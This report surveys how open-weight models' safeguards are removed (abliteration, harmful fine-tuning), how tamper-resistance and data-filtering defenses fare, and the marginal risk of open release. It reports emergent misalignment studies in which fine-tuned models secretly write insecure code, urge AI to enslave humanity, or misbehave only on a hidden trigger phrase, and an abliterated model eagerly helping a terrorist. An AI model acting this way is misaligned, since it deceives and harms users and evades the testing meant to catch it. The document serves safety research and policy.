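All 13 abliterated models failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as shipped and about 3 after abliteration. FAR.AI got a similar result for a Llama model of the same size, using a different method and different questions. When a self-declared terrorist asked for help setting up a fake charity, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused, but the abliterated version began "A clever and concerning plan!" and listed 20 tactics.

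Hadley reports a similar pattern in the July 2026 pilot run, which covered 27 models. Two of them were altered versions that strangers had published, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The test was easy for the models to pass because it asked a single question each time, with no follow-up or jailbreak.

Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark records whether a model gives the help a user requests, not whether the user could do anything with it, CBS News reports. A score of 3 therefore doesn't show that the altered Llama is dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a person may have been able to think of everything in a list of 20 tactics without it. In FAR.AI's terms, the benchmark measures compliance but not accuracy. Apart from one extremist's chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism also found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were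 using the models. Its separate list of more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant covers AI tools in general.

Hadley's organisation wants governments and developers to fund benchmarks like this one, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It also wants developers to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release with such a test. OpenAI came close when it tested gpt-oss by training versions of the model to be as harmful as possible.

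### Where people get altered models

Most people who use an altered model will not have altered it themselves. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 labelled as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories (the platform's word for project pages) in late September that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The difference is too large to be growth over a summer. Stokel-Walker counted by label, while the larger count includes anything advertised as uncensored. One altered model can also appear in many repositories, for instance in versions compressed for different computers, so neither figure is a count of distinct models.

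Abliterated copies also appear faster than they used to. According to ENTER.CO, an abliterated version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear in 2024, and less than three by 2026. Builds advertised as an abliterated version of one Alibaba model were online within a day of its release, and Tech Against Terrorism ran one of them on a laptop. A developer who discovers a problem in the first week after release may therefore be too late to fix it before modified copies are online.

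Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the company regularly acts against models that break its content policy. In November, Stokel-Walker reported that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but many others remained, and questioned how it was applying its policy on uncensored models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

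Jernite objects to treating "abliterated" as another word for "harmful". He argues that refusals can also block useful work. His example is from July, when commercial models refused to help his company investigate the break-in. This supports open weights better than it supports abliteration, because the investigators apparently got what they needed from GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place. The better argument for abliteration is that security testers need help with exploits and other attack tools, which models may refuse to give. Tom's Hardware says the altered models on Hugging Face are mainly meant for simulated attacks, although they work just as well for real ones.

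Tech Against Terrorism proposes that platforms hide altered copies that fail an independent test from search results and recommendations, and require proof of identity from anyone who wants one. It doesn't ask for an end to open release. Jernite says some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. Hiding the copies would probably stop some curious or impulsive people, the same group that a refusal stops. It would do little to stop anyone with a few thousand dollars and some technical skill, who could make their own, and it wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

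Other people sell access to an altered model and keep the files to themselves. Tech Against Terrorism found a self-described Nazi who had turned a model without safeguards into an extremist chatbot, which answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. He charged $14.88 for it, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. Hadley also describes a possible future service that would run a stripped version of a leading model from a country with lax rules and require only an account to use it. Such a service could justify itself with the defenders' case, which would be true for some customers. A sincere seller could vet customers and monitor their use, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Unlike a download, a paid service has an operator whom the authorities can find and shut down.

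People who download altered models also take a risk. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that a security researcher scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five "uncensored" models. Some of it could steal saved passwords and record keystrokes. Five is a small number compared with 29,000, but anyone who wants a model without safeguards has to trust whoever removed them.

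### What else the alteration changes

Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behaviour. Hadley writes that stripped models can do measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. He cites Aleksander Fafuła's July 2026 paper, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, on how abliteration shifts models' decisions. FAR.AI's smallest Llama model lost more of its general knowledge in fine-tuning than the largest did, and Anthropic's altered version of GLM-5.3 lost little. These results suggest that larger models tolerate alteration better, but that is only a guess because the two teams used different techniques. An average score can also hide a loss in some narrow skill that nobody tested.

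People can use the same access to change a model's opinions. Nous Research, an AI company in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to remove what it considered Chinese state propaganda. In the company's own tests, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 percent to 1 percent and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous Research called the original bias thin and easy to remove, and said the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". Somebody with worse intentions could presumably push a model's values the other way about as easily.

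In this case the company chose the new values and apparently got roughly what it wanted. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended.

### Emergent misalignment

In January 2026 *Nature* published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues. They had used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples were all about code, and none expressed hostility.

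The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it wished for or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, another model judged about 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to be misaligned, and none of the original's. Some answers said AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had led to bad behaviour more broadly.

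The 20 percent figure depends on which questions are asked. On a wider set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was closer to 6 percent. It also varied between models, reaching about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1 but staying much lower in most of the open-weight models tested. The model misbehaved more often when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code, as in its training.

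Two comparisons help locate the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class, and it showed almost no misalignment either. The assistant wrote the same flawed programs in the original training data, but there it was deceiving the user rather than doing what the user had asked.

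The team also made a jailbroken model for comparison. They fine-tuned it on a dataset in which a small share of the examples showed the assistant complying with harmful requests. The two models failed in nearly opposite ways:

| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions | Increase in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | about 20% | about 4 percentage points |
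| Jailbroken | about 0.5% | about 65 percentage points |

The insecure-code model would still usually refuse to help a criminal, but it might give an innocent user bad advice unprompted, which a test that only counts refusals would mostly miss. The jailbroken model helped the criminal and treated other people much as before.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of this training spread so far. One explanation is that a model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character would secretly give someone bad code, so the easiest way for the model to fit the examples is to play that character all the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found some support for this. It identified an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters, which became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening the pattern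 made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored good behaviour.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues put more weight on how easy different solutions are to learn. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), they trained models on bad medical advice and tried to get one that was harmful only about medicine. This worked only when they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general, which fitted the examples more efficiently. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a general character may be the efficient solution. But the result doesn't show whether "character" is a good description of what happens inside the network or just a convenient way to talk about it.

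A third idea, that bad fine-tuning only removes the safety training and exposes harmful behaviour underneath, looks less likely. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to remove. The jailbroken model is further evidence against the idea, because it lost most of its refusals without becoming hostile. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset how widely the harmful behaviour will spread.

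### Obedient models and hostile ones

For someone who wants help with a crime, the useful alterations are those that make the model obey. Abliteration does this, as does fine-tuning on examples of an assistant giving users the harmful help they request. Tech Against Terrorism's altered Llama praised the terrorist's plan and started helping with it, and Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 followed an instruction it had recognised as dangerous. Neither did anything its user hadn't requested, although the tests didn't check for that. If Fafuła is right about the side effects, abliterated models may also answer questions unrelated to harm differently from the originals.

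Broad hostility has so far come mostly from training a model to act against the person it should serve, by slipping flaws into their code or giving them bad medical advice. The class experiment suggests that the apparent purpose of the examples matters as much as their content. Obedient and hostile models aren't completely distinct, as the jailbroken model's 0.5 percent shows, and training a model on both kinds of example could make it both.

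A hostile model would be a poor tool for most criminals because it might sabotage their code too, but it could be more useful to someone who wants other people to run it. Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the eight questions when the phrase was present, and almost never otherwise. Someone could publish such a model as a helpful, uncensored copy of a popular release, and a downloader who tested it without knowing the phrase would probably find nothing wrong.

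## Which safeguards can survive open release

Only safeguards built into a model's weights remain after someone downloads it. The usual one, refusal training, can be removed for a few thousand dollars or less. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that last longer, either by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or by training its refusals to withstand tampering.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

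Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. The useful way to measure it is as a cost: the data, computing and skill that someone needs before the safeguard fails. The altered model also has to stay capable, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer do chemistry is little help to an attacker. If a is a way of altering the weights and a(w) is the altered model, then

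tamper resistance of w = lowest cost of any a for which a(w) gives harmful help and keeps most of its ability

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers who publish weights can only hope to make the work onerous. Anyone who downloads a model can set its weights to any values, and could even discard the published ones and train a model of the same design from scratch. Defeating a safeguard therefore never has to take more work than that training. In practice it takes far less, because the published weights already contain most of what the attacker wants.

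The order of events also favours the attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can examine the released weights before deciding how long to train.

Only one attacker has to pay to remove a safeguard from an open model, because others can download the result. Suppose removal costs $50,000, more than a curious individual would spend. If one group pays and 1,000 people download the modified model, the cost comes to $50 per person. A safeguard therefore has to be too expensive to remove even for the best-equipped person who would share the result. A weaker safeguard could still help by delaying removal. Copies of new models with their safeguards removed now appear within days, and a safeguard that took a year to defeat would give everyone else a year to prepare.

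### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before pretraining, is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which should take more work than restoring its willingness to answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered so that they would know little about biological threats.

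Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier could then screen the rest for documents to discard. For most of the training text, however, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms. This removed about 8 percent of the documents, many of them harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

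The team measured the result with the biology questions from the multiple-choice test that FAR.AI had given Llama. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of it right. On a version in which models could not compare the answer options, the filtered models scored at about chance. These models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The team caution that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

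They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 documents. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and covered about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models withstood all of it, which the team estimates is more than ten times as much hostile training as the best safeguards added after pretraining can withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

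The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate in Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, but they think the data would be harder to get. The creators of the multiple-choice test spent more than $200,000 on it and its documents, although that includes writing questions an attacker wouldn't need. A collection of truly dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and a group with such experts may have less need of the model.

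The attacker may not have to retrain the model. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights w, but the user could supply it through the prompt x. A model with web search could also find it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The model could still help a good deal by explaining a hard paper or applying it to a particular problem, and more capable models do this better.

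Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or together, held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Mixing false biology into the training text gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

The team used small models that it never trained to hold a conversation, and it stopped the training once the unfiltered model got half the original test right. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of how much practical help a model could give with a weapon. The results show that a model can still lack knowledge of a subject after a fairly serious attempt to teach it, but it is less clear whether this would be true of a leading model.

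### The failure in gpt-oss

Wallace and others got a different result with a larger model in 2025, finding filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. The two researchers who led *Deep Ignorance* also worked on the review, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate a failure of their own method.

The review suggests that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how developers carry it out. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong. OpenAI's filter may have been too narrow, or the problem may be the size of gpt-oss-120b, which is roughly 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. If they do, filtering will be least effective for the largest models,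 which most need it.

Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for entire technical fields but poorly for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as rudeness and willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness is harder to filter out because a model can learn it without any particular document.

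Biology fits this explanation fairly well. The details of how a virus spreads or how to grow it are mostly in a specialised literature that keyword searches can find, and most users would hardly miss it. Hacking fits much worse, because attackers and good programmers both need to understand how programs manage memory, how computers communicate and where programmers make mistakes. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skill.

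A filter on pretraining data also can't remove a skill that a model learns by trial and error afterwards. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training without repeating the pretraining. Part of this training rewarded the model for finding software flaws in simulated workspaces. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company wanted better flaw-finding but also got a much better exploit builder. The model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.ai could have left out the security tasks, but it would have lost the flaw-finding that defenders want, and the general coding tasks might still have taught the model some exploit building.

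### Training against simulated attacks

Filtering does little to reduce a model's willingness to assist, so other researchers try to make refusals harder to remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced an influential early method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In each round, the training software fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would, and checks whether the attacked version is still more likely to refuse than to help. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the model will refuse more often after the next attack.

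As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set it out, TAR looks for the weights w that minimise

average over simulated attacks a of R(a(w)) + λ × B(w)

R is high when the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than to refuse, so this term penalises weights that fail to resist the attack. B is high when the unattacked model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal processing drifts from the original model's. λ sets how much preserving ordinary ability matters relative to resisting attacks.

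The weakness is that the simulated attacks have to be short, because each one takes computing time and the training needs a great many. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while a real attacker can run thousands of steps.

Some later defences assume that an attacker will succeed in making the model harmful, and are designed to ruin its abilities when that happens. Zloczower and colleagues call this self-destruction. They sorted 15 defences into those that mainly block harmful learning and those that mainly cause self-destruction. They found that all 15 rely on limited assumptions about the attack, such as that it will resemble a short simulated one or change the weights only slightly. Kuo and colleagues found that some defences also fail against attackers who do no fine-tuning.

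### The tests of 2026

Until recently, each team mostly tested its own defence in its own way, and the results overstated how well the defences worked. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers often describe a defence as withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers who attack the same kinds of defence find that the best withstand several hundred.

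*TamperBench* puts many models through the same attacks. The main test covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to protect. Six of the nine attacks used harmful fine-tuning, two used harmless fine-tuning of the kind a business might do, and one interfered with the model's internal processing. For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful altered model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. They rated its answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful).

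Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of harmful fine-tuning called jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. The other kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by choosing a less effective one. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 or more, so size gave no protection.

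The protected models did little better. TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general test, while the unprotected version scored about 0.45. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model with such a large drop in performance for this little protection.

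Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and got much the same result, with one exception. When they limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster did almost nothing against the full attack, but this kind of protection might help a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples.

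Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences to four models and ran the same attack three times on each, at different learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale, though the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, three passes through 9,000 harmful examples erased nearly all the benefit of the defences. The defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

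One defence, VAA, did hold on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but it also lowered the model's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. On a Qwen model, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.363, but the attacker ended up with a much less capable model, which an attacker who wanted real expertise might regard as a failure. The team ran each combination only once, and they can't say whether VAA would have withstood a longer attack on Zephyr.

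If simulated attacks are too short, an obvious remedy is to make them longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does this with a method called PATCHER. It runs a simulated attack of several hundred steps and records the total change δ that the attack makes to the weights. It then trains the model to minimise

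α × L(w + δ) + (1 − α) × L(w)

where L is high when the model gives unsafe answers and α, usually one half, sets how much the attacked version counts. Because calculating δ is expensive, the software reuses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates, by which time it is somewhat out of date. Training takes about 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that a small Qwen model fully answered after an attack, for each source of the attacker's harmful examples.

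| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, the collection also used in the simulated attacks | 56% | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 71% |

The first row shows a large improvement, but it depends on the attacker using data much like the defender's. PATCHER made little difference on the least familiar collection. Since the attacker chooses the data after release, the last row is probably a better guide to what a downloader would face. PATCHER also became weaker as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, and lengthening it further helped less. The model tested had 1.5 billion weights, about one five-hundredth as many as GLM-5.3.

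Neither of the year's two broad tests included data filtering, so nobody has compared it with these defences under the same attacks at a realistic size. On present evidence, filtering is more durable than these defences where it works, but it covers fewer harms.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer who can't make the weights safe can at least learn more about them before publishing. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service or to selected testers, and publishes the weights later if the results are acceptable.

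Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for more safety testing. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company launched the model through its coding products and programming interface on August 14, 2026, and promised the weights in about two weeks. Z.ai said the model's cyber skills had improved faster than expected. The weights appeared on August 28 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

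Hosting a model before releasing its weights can reveal what people ask for and which wordings get past the refusals. The developer can fix such problems while there is only one copy. Outside testers may also find abilities that the developer missed. But customers of a hosted model can't alter its weights, so their use reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave once someone does alter them. To learn that, the developer or its partners have to remove the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's team did this after GLM-5.3's release and found that the refusals could be removed cheaply.

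A model can look safer while its developer hosts it than it will be once its weights are released. Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights, so a released copy would not include the screening or monitoring.

Delay can also give defenders a head start. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai used its systems to look for flaws in open-source software and reported 2,436 of them in 269 projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. This was a responsible use of the time, but two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of flaws and get users to install the fixes. Once the weights were out, anyone with enough hardware could start looking for the same flaws.

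Two of Z.ai's decisions made the delay less useful. It announced the approximate release date before the tests were finished, and a developer that has promised customers a model in two weeks will find it harder to withhold. It also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back the main model, and Flash later built a working exploit in Anthropic's tests. Testing one model does little good if another in the same family with similar skills is already public.

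Developers can't recall a model's weights after open release, even if they later discover a problem. Delaying release longer makes such a discovery less likely, but it also keeps the model from honest users for longer. The delay needed depends mainly on what testers try, since two days of trying to remove the model's safeguards may reveal more than two weeks of asking the unaltered model questions.

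### Restraints outside the model

The remaining options leave the weights as they are and act on the people and companies around them.

Platforms that distribute models can remove or hide altered copies, as Tech Against Terrorism has proposed, but they would first have to recognise them. Casper and colleagues call for better ways to trace where a model came from and how people use it. These could help a platform spot a stripped model re-uploaded under another name.

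Companies that run open models for others could restore most of the safeguards that open release removes by running classifiers, checking who their customers are and reporting serious misuse, and a law could require them to do so. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop, so most people who want to use it will have to pay a company with bigger machines. That company can see its customers' requests, just as the provider of a hosted model can.

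According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), Z.ai's licence requires some companies that offer GLM-5.3 as a service to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set threshold. Large, law-abiding companies will probably comply, but hosts below the threshold don't have to, and criminal hosts will ignore the licence.

Of the available safeguards, protecting the likely targets depends least on knowing who has the model. Once users install a fix for a software flaw, an exploit for that flaw stops working, whether the attacker wrote it with GLM-5.3, with a hosted model or by hand. Defenders can use the same open models to find flaws first. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a physical virus.

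The main argument for relying on these restraints is that they can be updated after release. The developer of a tamper-resistant model has to foresee every attack, but a hosting company can update its classifier the day after somebody finds a new attack. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on safeguards inside the model, also think open-weight models may need monitoring and protection beyond what those safeguards offer.

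These restraints have limits, though. Duties on hosts don't apply to people who run a model on their own machines, and that group will grow as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve. Nor do they apply to hosts in countries that impose no such duties, and a customer can switch to one of those in an afternoon. Monitoring would reduce honest users' privacy, which draws many of them to open models. A host that rents out raw computing power may not know that its customer is running a language model.

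Protecting targets takes money and time, and the targets with the least of both are often the easiest to attack. A large bank may install a security update within days, while a small hospital may run outdated software for years. Some targets can't be repaired. No update stops a person from believing a convincing fraudulent message, and checking DNA orders doesn't prevent an attack that needs no ordered DNA.

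## Does open release add to the harm?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, and rules for hosts and platforms don't cover everyone who runs a copy. But this doesn't show that publishing the weights leads to more harm, because an attacker might have done just as well with another model, or might fail even with this one.

### The argument against release

The case against publishing a highly capable model's weights depends on five claims:

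1. Attackers would gain an ability they lacked.
2. A hosted version of the model would have denied them that ability.
3. Some of them would manage to do harm with it.
4. The release would not help defenders enough to make up for that harm.
5. Nobody could undo the release.

Someone who accepts all five should want the model to stay hosted, at least for now. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies much of this reasoning to biology. A downloader could, for example, train the model further on specialist material such as virology protocols. People who favour open release usually grant that it is permanent, but argue about what attackers would gain and what everybody else would lose.

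### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model can be very good at helping criminals and still carry little marginal risk, if they can download an equally good one elsewhere. For one kind of attack,

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × h

where N is the number of would-be attackers, p₁ is the chance that each succeeds after the release, p₀ is the chance with the best tools they would otherwise have, and h is the average harm of a success.

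The following figures are invented. Suppose 200 people want to carry out an attack and 2 percent of them would succeed without the model, an average of 4 successes. The model raises the rate to 3 percent, or 6 successes, so it adds 2. But if another available model already gives a rate of 2.8 percent, or 5.6 successes, the release adds only 0.4.

The harm from 0.4 more successes depends on h. It is small if each success is a stolen email account and enormous if each is a pandemic. The formula holds N fixed, but if the new model is so easy to use that 100 more people try, there are 300 attackers and 9 successes, and the release adds 3.4 successes instead of 0.4.

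Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose developers publish ten models in turn, and each raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points.

| Models released | Success rate | Successes among 200 attackers | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.2% | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

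A rule that allowed any release adding fewer than 0.5 successes would allow all ten, and successful attacks would double. Comparing every model with the original 2 percent would show this increase, but it would attribute the effect of all ten releases to the tenth developer. If only that developer withheld its model, that would prevent 0.4 successes. The increase from its own model is therefore the right figure for a company deciding whether to release it, while a government writing a rule for every company should look at the total increase.

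### What attackers already have

One objection is that attackers don't need the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without such models can already find many of the software flaws that Mythos finds. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

But the researchers who can do this are experts, and a criminal may not be able to get their skills or Aisle's system. The value of p₀ depends on the tools that the attackers in question can obtain and use. It may be close to p₁ for an expert, but the gap could be large for a beginner. To estimate marginal risk, a developer therefore has to compare its model, with the safeguards removed, to the alternatives.

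### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not have built such a model from scratch.

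They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them, and found that it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of it made for the purpose. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. They tested it on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks.

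The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields. A model rated High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also tested three open-weight models for biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Field | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
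|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Generally the best, often by a small margin; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web search in SecureBio's tests |
| Hacking | No better on any test; both models failed every simulated network unless they got hints | Not compared |

The hacking practice barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and abandoning good ideas too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract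 attention.

The study also helps explain why data filtering failed in gpt-oss, whose biology scores were about what one would expect without any filtering. OpenAI had reused an older filter and cut several biology-related datasets by only about half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document their filter flagged.

The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they understated what an attacker could already get from those and made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. But in biology they made it look safer than it was by comparing it with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what a skilled attacker could extract from the hosted model. A real attacker would have had to get past o3's safeguards first, so the comparison leaves out part of what the open release added.

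According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish, though they expected the release to add a little biological capability. Because OpenAI was judging its own product, SecureBio's independent tests are a useful check.

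The study's findings are now more out of date than its method. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that even the best models struggled to carry out a complex attack from beginning to end. About fourteen months later Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of the company's 13 simulated attacks. According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A developer repeating the study now would compare its model with much stronger open ones, so it could find a small marginal risk even for a far more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels of risk without a clear jump at any one release, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

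### How far open models trail

If the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a closed model's abilities soon become available without its provider's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

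The institute compared two open models with older closed ones. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks to attack. The attack on the main network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and might take a human expert 20 hours.

| Open model | Closed models it matched on the short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Got as far as Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
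| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

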